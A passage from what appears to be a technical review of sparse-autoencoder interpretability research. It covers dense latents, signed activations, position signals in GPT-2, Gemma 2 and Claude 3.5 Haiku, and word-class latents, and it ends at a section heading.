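If opposite pairs arise because latents can't take negative values, allowing negative values should make the pairs unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues built a dictionary that allows them. Its activation function, AbsTopK, keeps the k entries that are largest in absolute value and preserves their signs, so one latent can represent two opposite directions. In one example, a latent took a positive value on "man" and a negative value on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. In tests on four language models, including GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, AbsTopK dictionaries reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU ones at most levels of sparsity.

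*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found more mixed results. On synthetic data, allowing negative values reduced the reconstruction error by around 30% to 40%. On real activations from a language model and a vision model, AbsTopK reconstructed worse than TopK but produced the most stable dictionaries for both models. The worse reconstruction is a little surprising, because a signed latent can replace two ordinary ones, which effectively gives AbsTopK twice the capacity for the same number of latents. It may reflect differences in training.

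None of these measurements includes a count of opposite pairs, which would test directly whether signed latents eliminate them. Dorrell writes that they do and credits Sun and colleagues with the finding, but Sun and colleagues measured antipodality only for TopK and JumpReLU. The prediction follows so closely from the arithmetic that it would be strange if it failed. Still, signed latents would only halve the number of latents per dense signal. They would also double the density, since one latent would fire on 62% of tokens where two had each fired on 31%.

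### Principal components

One simple hypothesis is that dense latents simply lie along the principal components of the residual stream, the perpendicular axes of greatest variance found by principal component analysis (PCA).

The hypothesis is roughly right when sparsity pressure is weak, as in the dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small with k = 256 to 512. In the derivation, the effective penalty on each firing falls as k grows, so more directions are worth using on almost every token. With k = 512, a dictionary could hold 512 opposite pairs, one for each of the largest components, and use one latent from every pair on each token. Each of the 1,024 latents would then fire on about half of all tokens.

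Over the same range of k, the smooth curve relating k to reconstruction error also bent noticeably, and at k = 512 the error depended much less on the number of latents in the dictionary. We would expect this from a PCA-like solution, which needs only enough latents to cover its axes. The dictionary with only 2,048 latents and k = 256 may have been an intermediate case.

At ordinary levels of sparsity, the hypothesis mostly fails. Stolfo and colleagues initially reported that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance in the residual stream. A later, fuller study by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found much more limited alignment. In Gemma 2 2B, one opposite pair consistently tracked the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.75, but the other dense latents did not lie mainly along that component or even within the space spanned by the first five. The pair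 that tracked the first component was generally hard to interpret. At layer 12, changing the L0 or the dictionary size neither removed such latents nor produced many more.

If the dense part of the residual stream were Gaussian, with clearly different variances along different axes, the L0 loss would favour pairs of latents along the principal axes. The loss from a signal levels off near λ per token however large its variance is, so the total is lowest when the variance is concentrated on as few axes as possible. The dense latents do not line up with the principal axes, which suggests, but does not prove, that they follow some other structure in the data.

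Several dense signals may also have similar variances. The cloud is then nearly round, and rotating all the pairs together barely changes the loss. Training would recover the same subspace each time, but the axes within it would be more or less arbitrary. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports something close to this. The space spanned by the frequent latents was stable across random seeds, but the individual latents were not. A dense latent that a researcher can't interpret might therefore be a mixture of signals that would each make sense separately.

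### Similarity to the decoder bias

Some dense latents also line up with the decoder bias, the constant vector c. Sun and colleagues compared decoder vectors from all layers with the bias at the same layer, ignoring sign. They found a distinct group of latents that were both frequent and closely aligned with the bias. The workshop paper also describes this similarity as unique to frequent latents.

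A pair of latents parallel to c could reflect real variation in the residual stream rather than an artifact of the autoencoder, even though c is a parameter of the autoencoder and not of the language model. Suppose the vectors in the stream share a common direction but extend along it by different amounts on different tokens. The constant c would then point in that direction and supply the average amount, and the two latents would add to it or subtract from it where necessary. Nobody appears to have checked whether this explains the latents. If it does, the variation they reflect may still have no meaning beyond the length of the vector.

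Because of c, a latent's density also depends on whether the dictionary suits the activations it receives. Dorrell applied a dictionary trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small to other layers without changing it. One latent that fired on 1% to 3% of tokens at layer 8 fired on 84% to 99% at layer 10, where the dictionary reconstructed the stream poorly. A shift in the average vector between the layers would have this effect, since c would no longer be in the middle of the data and nearly every token could fall on the same side of it.

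## Position embeddings in the first layer of GPT-2

In most layers, nobody knows exactly what the residual stream contains, so it is hard to check whether a dictionary has found the right latents. The stream that enters the first layer of GPT-2 small is an exception. At that point, the vector for each token is

x = t + p

where t is the token's embedding and p is a vector for its position in the context. GPT-2 learned both sets of vectors in training. No attention or MLP block has run yet, so x contains nothing else. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and contexts of 128 tokens, there are about 6.4 million possible inputs, and a computer can generate all of them.

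In a short, informal study of one dictionary, Chughtai and Lau (2024) tested whether it separates token and position information into different latents. It largely does. But most of the position latents are not dense, even though every token has a position, and they fail on positions that were not in the dictionary's training data.

### The position vectors

GPT-2 small has 1,024 position vectors, one for each position in its context window. Each vector has 768 coordinates, but Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions account for about 90% of the variance among them, and that the vectors form a helix in those dimensions. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models he plotted had a clear helix.

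The early positions don't fit it well. Yedidia left out the first position, which is always an outlier, and the fit improved considerably in OpenAI's models when he also dropped the rest of the first 100. Those models space the first few positions further apart than later ones. The lengths of the vectors also vary less after the start, and Gibson (2025) found only moderate variation past the first 100 positions.

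Adding p to t causes little interference between the two, because the token embeddings lie mostly outside the three dimensions that contain the helix.

If the positions lay along a straight line, the argument for opposite pairs would apply directly. A dictionary would then need two dense latents, much like the position pair that Gao and colleagues found at layer 8. Other solutions are possible when the positions lie along a curve.

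### Separating tokens from positions

The dictionary is one of twelve from Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). Bloom trained each one on 300 million tokens of web text, in contexts of 128 tokens, with an L1 penalty. The one for the model's input, usually called layer 0, has 24,576 latents and explains 99% of the variance. Replacing the true vectors with its output raises GPT-2's average prediction loss only from about 3.3 to 3.32. Bloom gives its L0 as 12.24 in his table but as 5 in his summary.

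Chughtai and Lau's hypothesis was that the value of each latent has the form

fᵢ = gᵢ(token) + hᵢ(position)

where one of the two functions is zero everywhere. Before the activation function, a latent's value is eᵢ·t + eᵢ·p + bᵢ, which is always a token part plus a position part. The hypothesis therefore requires one of those parts to be nearly constant, so that the bias can absorb it. That isn't guaranteed. A latent could, for instance, fire on a certain word only when it appears early in the context.

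To find the position latents, they averaged each latent's value over all tokens at every position and took the highest average:

position score = maximum over positions of (mean over tokens of fᵢ)

A latent that takes the value 10 at position 3 for every token scores 10. One that takes the value 10 on a single token, wherever it appears, scores 10 divided by 50,000, or 0.0002. The scores dropped steeply, and only about 50 latents, 0.2% of the dictionary, stood out.

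A latent for a broad class of tokens, such as those that begin with a space, would score well without tracking position, because its average would be high at every position. Chughtai and Lau therefore also looked at how much each latent varied between tokens at the same position. Many of the high-scoring latents varied little, whereas a latent for tokens that begin with a space would vary more. They concluded that token and position latents are almost entirely separate in this layer.

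They did not expect the separation to last, because attention starts to mix the two kinds of information in the first block. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) offers some support for this in the case of token information. It examined 3.5 million latents from five models and found that latents for a single vocabulary item and its variants are concentrated in layer 0. In GPT-2 small, it found a sharp transition in the early layers.

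### Fifty latents for 128 positions

Before the activation function, a position latent's value is close to a sine wave along the context, as expected for a helix, whose projection onto a line perpendicular to its axis is a sine wave. Most of the wave lies below zero, where ReLU removes it. Only one crest rises above zero within the 128 positions, so the latent fires only on one stretch of neighbouring positions.

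A latent is active over a shorter stretch of positions when its cut-off is closer to the crest of the wave. If it fires only where the wave exceeds 90% of its maximum, it is active for about 14% of a full cycle. With a cut-off of 99%, it is active for about 4.5%.

A latent that covers five of the 128 positions fires on 3.9% of tokens, and one that covers a single position fires on 0.8%. A latent would have to cover at least 13 positions to count as dense. A few may, but the group as a whole is unlikely to be dense. The 50 latents could have an average density above 10% only if more than five of them were active on a typical token, which would be a large share of an L0 of 12 and impossible with an L0 of 5.

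So a signal can be present on every token without producing dense latents. A dictionary whose density histogram shows no dense latents might still represent such signals, split across several latents.

The pieces are shorter at the start of the context. Each of the first few positions has one or more latents of its own, while later positions share latents. The early latents also fire more strongly. Both facts fit the geometry, because the early position vectors are further apart. If two positions share a latent, the dictionary gives them nearly the same position vector, and the resulting error grows with the squared distance between the true vectors. That distance is small for neighbouring positions later in the context.

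Chughtai and Lau guessed that the number of position latents would rise predictably with dictionary size, and suggested position embeddings as a test case for how latents split as dictionaries grow.

### Why a curve ends up in pieces

To see why training tends to produce local latents, suppose the position vectors lie on a circle of radius 1 centred on the constant c. Four latents, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes, could reconstruct every point. But each would fire on up to half of all tokens, so this solution is dense.

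The two pairs of opposite latents also incur a relatively large sparsity penalty. To reconstruct a point at angle θ on the unit circle, their values must add up to |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 4/π, or about 1.27, around the circle. A single latent pointing directly at that point needs a value of only 1. With a small L1 penalty, many latents spaced around the circle therefore incur about a fifth less loss than the two pairs. They also incur less loss under an L0 penalty, unless it is very small. The pairs need two active latents on nearly every token, whereas 24 evenly spaced latents, used one at a time, leave an average squared error of only 0.6% of the squared radius.

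When a signal lies along a straight line, adding more latents has no such benefit, because two latents already point exactly at every value. Whether a signal produces dense latents therefore depends on its shape as well as on how often it is present.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained dictionaries on points from a circle, using ReLU and an L1 penalty. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions.) The loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents grew, and stopped improving only after dozens of latents represented the circle. They worry that a large dictionary might use its latents to represent ever finer pieces of common curves instead of learning rare features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, because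 a single curve took up most of the other latents.

GPT-2's position curve did not fill the dictionary in this way. Every token has a position, yet only about 50 of the 24,576 latents represent position. This is weak evidence about other curves, though, because the dictionary was trained on only 128 distinct positions, and a separate latent for each would have taken up little of it.

In the same experiments, however, the dictionaries did not divide the shape into small pieces when the points varied in their distance from the origin as well as in their direction. This is probably because a cut-off that makes a latent selective for short vectors makes it much less selective for long ones. The problem doesn't arise in layer 0, where each position has exactly one vector. Deeper in the model, the strength of the position signal may vary from token to token, which could help explain why Gao and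 colleagues found broad, dense position latents at layer 8. This is only a guess, and another possible explanation is that the signal is straighter there.

Dictionaries also divide up curves that a model computes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined representations of years, days of the week, colours and other graded concepts at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. A small fixed group of latents could in principle span the space that contains each curve, but none of the five kinds of SAE they trained found such a solution. The latents instead covered overlapping regions, often redundantly. Most dictionaries represented years with some latents for the last digit, which fired on one year in every ten, and others that carried information about the decade.

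This pattern doesn't hold for every ordered quantity either. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) tested four, including bracket depth and indentation, in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. Local latents appeared along a one-dimensional curve when a token's identity alone determined the quantity. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representation had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

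### What the labels leave out

Each position latent in GPT-2's layer 0 is highly interpretable by the usual standards. A simple label such as "fires on positions 40 to 44" would accurately and completely describe when the latent is active.

Chughtai and Lau still object that labels of this kind lose the geometry. A list of 50 ranges gives the order of the positions but not the distances and angles between their vectors, so nobody could work out from it that the vectors form a helix. The decoder matrix contains that information, but Chughtai and Lau don't consider displaying a large matrix of numbers an explanation.

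In the discussion of Yedidia's post, one reader suggested that a helix could make it easy for the model to look back a fixed number of tokens. A step of N positions along a helix is the same rotation and shift wherever it starts, so an attention head could learn this transformation once and apply it throughout the context. This is plausible, but the helix alone doesn't show that GPT-2 uses it this way.

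*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a related task, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve, which families of sparse latents divide into pieces. Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Attention heads then transform the curve to line up the current count with the line width, which lets the model detect when the end of the line is near. This operation acts on the whole curve, so a description of one latent at a time would miss it.

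### Beyond the training context

GPT-2 small can process 1,024 tokens, but the dictionary's training data covered only the first 128 positions. Chughtai and Lau generated inputs for later positions and found that all parts of the dictionary failed on them.

The position latents fired at positions far outside their original ranges, as if late tokens were near the start of the context. The token latents also became noisy, even though the tokens had not changed. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" fired late in the context on the word fragment "leep".

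The encoder formula explains both failures. Training adjusts a token latent's eᵢ so that eᵢ·p stays nearly constant, but only over the position vectors in the training data. A new p can push many token latents above zero when their tokens are absent, and the decoder then adds those latents' vectors to the reconstruction. The reconstruction also lacks the new position's component, because the dictionary has no latent for it.

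Past the training context, the dictionary's total error was significantly larger than that of a random vector of similar length. In 768 dimensions, two unrelated vectors of length r are nearly at right angles, so the squared distance between them is about 2r². The dictionary therefore did much worse than if it had output zero, which would give an error of only r².

The problem had first come up in the discussion of Bloom's release, when another researcher tested the dictionaries and measured far worse prediction losses than Bloom had. Logan Riggs traced the difference to the other researcher's use of contexts longer than Bloom's 128 tokens. The two sets of results agreed on 128-token contexts.

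The dictionaries for the later layers of GPT-2 small also perform worse past position 128, though they deteriorate less than those for the early layers. Unfamiliar position vectors may not fully explain this, because the residual stream's norm is about ten times larger after the first block than before it, so the original position vector is only a small part of the stream. Chughtai and Lau thought a little extra training on longer contexts might repair the layer-0 dictionary.

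### Position and training text in later dictionaries

Later experiments with TopK dictionaries show that the helix still affects the deeper layers of GPT-2 small. Over the full 1,024 tokens, the average value of the latents rises and falls about twice in most layers, consistent with the helix's roughly two turns. In layers 1 to 3 it rises and falls four times, for reasons that remain unclear. The pattern vanishes when the position vectors are zeroed or shuffled, which is good evidence that they cause it.

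In the same experiments, the choice of training text affected which latents a dictionary learned more than the random seed did. Only 6% to 29% of latents had a close match, judged by their decoder vectors, in a dictionary trained on a different collection of text. When only the seed differed, about 55% or more had a match. The dictionaries still reconstructed each other's text fairly well, so different sets of latents can cover much the same space.

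Position latents should be among the latents that recur in dictionaries trained on different text, since GPT-2 adds the same position vectors whatever the topic. Computing position scores for layer-0 dictionaries trained on different text collections would be an easy way to check this. Even if the same curve is always present, the latents could divide it at different points.

### Rotary position encoding

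Most recent language models don't add position vectors to the residual stream. They use rotary encoding, which acts inside the attention heads. A head compares a query vector q from the current token with a key vector k from an earlier one. Rotary encoding first rotates each vector by angles proportional to its position. If Rₘ is the rotation for position m, the comparison becomes

(Rₘq)·(Rₙk) = q·(Rₙ₋ₘk)

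so position enters the comparison only through the distance between the two tokens, n − m. GPT-2's encoding is absolute by contrast, because each position has a fixed vector of its own.

In a rotary model, the input to the first layer is the token embedding alone, so a layer-0 dictionary has no position signal to represent, and a longer context can't introduce unfamiliar position vectors. Dictionaries for these models should therefore work better on long contexts, and the evidence suggests that they do.

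The researcher who had questioned Bloom's losses ran the same test on a dictionary for Pythia-70M, a small rotary model, and the dictionary's performance did not collapse after 128 tokens. This comparison does not isolate the effect of rotary embeddings, because the Pythia dictionary's training data also included sequences of varying length. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on Llama 3.1 8B, another rotary model, applying dictionaries trained on contexts of up to 1,024 tokens to documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was only 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55.

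Small average errors do not show that every latent keeps its meaning in long contexts, because a few position latents could fail without changing the average much. Position can also enter the residual stream of a model with rotary encoding, since attention and MLP blocks can compute it and write it there. In Gemma 2, which is also a rotary model, Sun and colleagues found dense latents that track position in the context, the paragraph and the sentence.

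## Position in the context, paragraph and sentence in deeper layers

Gemma 2 adds no position vectors to the residual stream, so its blocks must compute the position signals that its dense latents track. They can do this through attention, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The number of tokens it can attend to therefore grows by one at each position, and a head's output can depend on that number.

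### How attention can count

The clearest evidence comes from models with no position encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained several such models in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. The largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for the same architecture with learned position vectors. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a token's position from its vector in the residual stream. The probes did no better than chance at the first layer, but they could estimate position within four layers. By the middle of the model, they did about as well as probes on the model with position vectors.

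The causal mask, which restricts attention to earlier tokens, seems to make this possible. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that without the mask, attention treats the other tokens as an unordered set. When Haviv and colleagues trained a model to fill in missing words without a causal mask, leaving out the position encoding raised its perplexity from about 4 to 147.

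A head could count tokens by spreading its attention evenly over the n tokens it can see. The first token then gets a weight of 1/n, and if that token's vector is distinctive, later blocks can read the position from how much of it the head's output contains. The signal soon becomes hard to read, because the weight falls from 10% to 9.1% between the tenth and eleventh tokens but only from 0.2% to 0.1996% between the 500th and 501st. The probes also became less precise later in the sequence.

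Position can enter the stream without any training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a probe could estimate position from a transformer with random, frozen weights and random input vectors, and that its estimates were more accurate at deeper layers. One likely reason is that an average of n unrelated vectors gets shorter as n grows. So a correlation between position and a direction in the stream is weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

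To track position in a sentence or paragraph, a head needs a starting point that changes with each new sentence or paragraph. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda guessed that heads count from a nearby full stop or newline. In his example, a head gives the full stop a score of 3, gives each token that begins with a space a score of 1, and ignores everything else. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the share that goes to the words is 12% after one word, 21% after two, 73% after twenty and 74% after twenty-one. Because the share changes less with each added word, it gives a much less precise position twenty words in than at the start.

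Nanda ran a one-afternoon experiment on GPT-2 small with Wes Gurnee. They gave the model a fixed opening followed by seven random words, each one to three tokens long, and trained a probe on the residual stream after layer 3 to predict which of the seven words a token belonged to. The probe did better than the token's absolute position alone would allow, especially for the first few words. The limitations Nanda lists include that word number and absolute position were still correlated, and that he didn't test whether the model uses the signal.

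### Three kinds of position latent in Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues searched systematically for position latents in the public *Gemma Scope* dictionaries (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained on every layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each dense latent, they projected the residual stream at every token in 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens onto the latent's decoder vector. They then correlated this projection with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the context, as proxies for its position in the sentence, paragraph and context.

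Sun and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares only the order of two sets of values. It equals 1 if one quantity always rises with the other, even if the relationship is curved, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Most latents had low correlations, with groups of outliers well above the rest. Sun and colleagues classified a latent as tracking position if ρ was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

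They used the projection instead of the latent's activation because they suspected that the direction carries position whether or not the latent is above its JumpReLU threshold. The activation is zero on every token below the threshold, which erases any order among those tokens. For an opposite pair, the projection also covers both halves of the line at once, so the two latents get ρ values of nearly equal size but opposite sign. The test will therefore usually count one position signal as two latents.

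Sentence and paragraph latents were common before layer 10 of the model's 26 layers, while context latents appeared throughout. Layer 5 has good examples of all three types. Latent 4341 responds to the beginnings of sentences, and also strongly to topic sentences. Latent 8680 responds to the beginnings of paragraphs, and latent 697 tracks position in the context.

Sun and colleagues also inserted extra newlines into a text, as if to format it, without starting new paragraphs. Latent 8680 did not respond to them, so it evidently doesn't just track the number of tokens since the last newline, even though the researchers used that distance to find it. This is a single illustrated example, and it doesn't show what the latent does respond to. The model might detect a paragraph break from a change of subject, or from the kind of sentence that usually opens a paragraph.

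### Overlapping signals

The sentence and paragraph categories are hard to separate because a newline often follows a full stop. Latents that correlated strongly with one distance also tended to correlate with the other. Sun and colleagues counted latents that passed both tests as sentence latents, so their totals may understate the number of latents that track paragraphs.

The overlap may be more than a measurement problem. Dense latents don't necessarily align with single features, and Sun and colleagues suggest that some may combine two related features. Latent 4341 could be an example, since topic sentences usually come first in a paragraph. One could check this by comparing tokens equally far from the last newline but at different distances from the last full stop.

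The cut-off is also fairly low. At a correlation of 0.4, position may account for only about a sixth of the variation in the projections' ranks. Other properties of the text could produce a correlation of that size, especially with position in the context. For example, language models generally predict later tokens better, so projections onto a direction that represents the model's confidence would rise along the context even though the direction doesn't represent position.

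However, the test misses any latent that responds most strongly in the middle of a range. If a latent's value rises and then falls symmetrically along the context, its rank correlation with position is zero, even if it marks a position precisely. The latents for a few neighbouring positions in GPT-2's first layer would mostly fail this test too, even if they were dense.

Sun and colleagues argue that a dense position signal makes sense because position is always relevant. For example, predicting a full stop requires information about roughly how far into the sentence the model is. This is plausible, but their evidence for these latents consists of correlations and examples. They intervened on other kinds of dense latent and measured the effect on the model's output, and the same experiment would be valuable here. If a sentence latent does what they suggest, changing its value should make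 a full stop more or less likely.

### The first token

In most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's vector is over ten times as long as later ones. It seems to serve as an attention sink, where a head can place attention that isn't useful elsewhere. The head can't attend to nothing, because its attention weights must add up to one.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) explains how attending to the first token switches off a head in GPT-2 medium. For the median head, the vector copied from the first token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Such a head therefore writes a vector at most about a tenth as long as usual when it puts 95% of its attention on the first token. Some neurons seem to control whether this happens. Removing one layer-4 neuron's contribution to a layer-5 head made the head attend less to the first token and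 lengthened its output.

Reconstructing the long vector well could matter more to a dictionary's training loss than reconstructing all the other vectors in the context combined. If one vector in a 64-token context is ten times as long as the others, its squared length is 100 times that of each other vector, or about 61% of the total for the context. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling every vector to the same length before training. Lieberum and colleagues left the start-of-sequence token out of the training data, so training did not encourage their dictionaries to learn a latent for it. The context latents in Gemma 2 must therefore reflect differences among later tokens.

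In GPT-2 small, the dictionaries learn a first-token latent. Its large value is nearly constant because the vector at the first position is much the same in every text. The latent also has many small values, apparently from interference. TopK may help explain why there are so many, because it ranks a latent only against the others on the same token, so a slight overlap can be enough to put the first-token latent among the k largest.

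A cut-off between the large value and the small ones would remove the apparent noise and still detect every first token, reducing the latent's density from about 30% to 1.6%. A similar cut-off would damage a latent that rises gradually along the context, because its small values also carry information. The distribution of a latent's values is therefore one way to distinguish a rare signal surrounded by noise from a truly dense one.

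### Reconstruction error along the context

Dictionaries reconstruct later tokens less accurately. Gao and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small and suggested that the residual stream represents more features at later positions. A TopK dictionary can't use more latents where there is more to represent.

Lieberum and colleagues measured the error of JumpReLU dictionaries at each position in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. In the residual stream, the error rose quickly from almost zero over the first few tokens, then more slowly, and eventually levelled off. In the attention outputs, it was almost flat after 100 tokens. In the MLP outputs, it peaked at about the tenth token and then declined slightly. They speculate that attention benefits from a long context while MLPs mostly do local work, such as recognising short phrases.

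The higher error at later positions fits the idea that later vectors contain more features. The vector at the second position can depend on only two tokens, so it has a limited number of possible values, while the vector at position 500 may carry information from hundreds of tokens. But nobody has counted the features directly, and the higher error doesn't show that a dictionary represents position itself badly. The error's effect on the model's predictions was too noisy to measure well, though it seemed slightly smaller for the first few tokens.

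The trend complicates the search for position latents. If more features are present later in the context, a latent that responds weakly to many of them will also activate more strongly as the context goes on. It would look like a position latent but would be the kind of noisy mixture that Sun and colleagues suspect some dense latents are.

### Position neurons

Neurons that track position are useful evidence because they are part of the language model, so they don't depend on a dictionary. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared neuron activations on 100 million tokens across GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. Some of these neurons activated depending on absolute position, regardless of the token or context.

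The team measured the mutual information between activation and position, which detects any consistent relationship, including one that rises and falls. The neurons showed a variety of patterns and were concentrated in layers 0 to 2. This somewhat puzzled the researchers because GPT-2 could have learned the same patterns in the position vectors it adds before the first layer.

Sun and colleagues consider their context latents similar to these neurons, and they know of no earlier description of the sentence and paragraph kinds. Their context latents appear throughout Gemma 2, while the neurons are mostly in GPT-2's first layers. These findings would be compatible even in the same model, because the residual stream can carry a signal through many layers after a neuron writes it. The neurons also recur across separately trained models, which is a good reason to think that tracking position is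 useful to a model and that the signal is not an artifact of the dictionaries.

### Counting characters in a line

The best evidence that a model uses a position signal comes from a study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Gurnee and colleagues first published in October 2025. The model has to count the characters in the current line, although its input consists of tokens of varying length. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, they found ten that track this count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so usually two are active at a time. The ranges get wider as the count increases.

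The count begins much as Nanda guessed for words. Heads in the first layer attend to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. Each head switches at a different distance from the newline and adjusts its estimate for token length. The combined output of five heads predicts the count quite well, and heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

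Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count. About 95% of the variation in the average vectors for different counts lies in six dimensions. Removing those dimensions from the stream made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline, but not elsewhere. In a text that was 42 characters into a line, they also replaced the part of the stream that represents the count with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line before the word "aluminum".

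The team also exploited the heads' reliance on newlines by inserting the characters "@@" into ordinary text. In listings of changes to computer code, these characters can mark a new place from which to count. Some of the heads attended to them as well as to the newline, and the model became much less likely to predict a line break. Most of the other 180 character pairs the team tried had only moderate effects.

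A model can also represent a count before the count influences its predictions. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small model as it learned to break lines. Early in training, removing the dimensions for the count had no effect, but their influence on predictions grew as the curve formed.

A high correlation in the Gemma 2 test also doesn't show that the signal lies along a straight line. In Haiku, a single direction after layer 1 explains 98.5% of the variance in character count, yet the counts lie along a twisting curve. What looks like one context latent could be the projection of such a curve onto a single direction.

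Gurnee and colleagues explain why a curve suits this task. If 150 counts lay along a straight line, far enough apart to distinguish neighbours, the vectors at the far end would be very long. Transformers also rescale vectors before each block, which removes most differences in length. Along a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions.

Each latent covers only part of the curve but isn't necessarily sparse. In text with 80 characters per line, a latent that is active from 35 to 55 characters would fire on about a quarter of tokens. It might fire far less often on text without fixed line widths. Three dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into similar ranges, so the larger ones did not cut the curve into ever finer pieces, which Michaud and colleagues had feared they would. Some latents did specialise further and responded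 more strongly on long lines or near the end of a line.

It isn't clear why Haiku's line count appears as a series of local latents while Gemma's position latents rise or fall over a whole sentence or context. The tasks may require different precision. A single character can decide whether a word fits on a line, but a rough estimate of a sentence's length may be enough to predict a full stop. Gemma may also have local latents that a search for steadily rising or falling signals would miss. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on openly available models, found latents whose activation rises and then falls with position in the line.

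The follow-up also found that automatically generated labels often miss what these latents do. Similarly, Anthropic's team saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and understood how they differed only after testing them on text with controlled line widths. A person who reads a latent's strongest examples sees the words but has no reason to count the characters before them. Some dense latents that researchers have judged uninterpretable may therefore track a kind of position that researchers haven't measured.

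## Dense latents for word class, topic and output

Position accounts for only some of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues describe four other main kinds, besides a few latents that follow the first principal component. In early layers, some dense latents fire mostly on nouns, verbs and other content words. In the middle layers, some stay active over long stretches of text and switch on or off when the topic changes. Near the output, some affect how confident the model is in its prediction, and others raise the probability of next tokens that start with a particular letter.

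The team sorted the latents with automatic tests, each with its own cut-off. When a latent passed two tests, they kept the label from the test they trusted more. The word-class test was their second least trusted, so their chart of the kinds of latents in each layer may understate how many depend on word class.

### Nouns, verbs and other meaningful words

To test for word class, Sun and colleagues recorded when each dense latent fired on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts with a part-of-speech tag on every word. They merged the tags into broader classes, such as nouns and verbs, and measured how well membership in a class predicted that a latent would fire. Their measure, AUC, is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect prediction. When the prediction and the outcome are both yes or no, it is the average of two shares:

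AUC = ½ × (share of the latent's active tokens that are in the class + share of its inactive tokens that are not)

Most single word classes, including verbs, articles, prepositions and conjunctions, predicted poorly, but nouns and proper nouns together did better. Sun and colleagues then pooled nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a class of "meaningful words", which reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. They counted a latent as a meaningful-word latent if its AUC was above 0.75.

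The pooled class is partly fitted to the results, because the team turned to it after the narrower classes had fallen short. The cut-off is also easier to pass than it looks, so passing it doesn't show whether a latent tracks all meaningful words or only some of them. Suppose half of all tokens are meaningful words. A latent that fires on 40% of tokens scores 0.8 if 86% of those tokens are meaningful words, which is decent evidence that it tracks the whole class. But a latent that fires on 15% of tokens, all of them meaningful words, scores 0.79 even though it misses 70% of the class. A latent that fires only on meaningful words scores above 0.75 however rarely it fires.

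In layer 2, latent 15089 fires on meaningful words, while its opposite partner, 13092, fires on function words such as "the" and "in" but also on proper nouns. In layer 3, latent 7507 fires selectively on proper nouns.

The odd place of proper nouns in the layer-2 pair could come from the dictionary, even if the model represents a single clean class. Dorrell proved that in an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty, no latent fires only on tokens where some other latent is active. A latent for proper nouns would break this rule if a latent for meaningful words fired on every proper noun. Training can avoid this by stopping the broader latent from firing on proper nouns. The Gemma 2 dictionaries use an L0 penalty, which the proof doesn't cover, but that penalty is also lower when one latent fires on a token instead of two.

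Word classes don't correspond one-to-one with latents in other models either. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, studied a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for a late layer of Llama 3 8B. For each part of speech, they ranked the latents by how much each helped a classifier recognise it, then selected latents from the top until at least one was active on 95% of the tokens in that class. The groups contained 498 latents altogether, and a classifier using only these did about as well as one using the whole dictionary.

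However, the groups overlapped. In short test sentences, they responded to 94% of the words they should have, but only 19% of their responses were to the right part of speech. Some errors came from latents that responded to the first token of a sentence, whatever its part of speech. The groups contain latents of any density, so the result is only indirect evidence about dense ones, but it fits Sun and colleagues' finding that narrow grammatical classes predict single latents poorly.

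Much of the information about word class is in the token itself. Bondielli and colleagues' classifier was right 88% of the time using only the token embeddings, before any layer had added context, and 92% of the time at layer 30. A meaningful-word latent in layer 2 might therefore reflect a property of the token rather than an analysis of the sentence. Words with two roles, such as "can" as an auxiliary and as a verb meaning "to preserve", would help distinguish these possibilities.

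Sun and colleagues did not intervene on the meaningful-word latents, so the evidence for them is correlational. It shows that the early residual stream contains a frequent signal related to word class, but it does not show that later layers use that signal.

### Latents that switch with the topic

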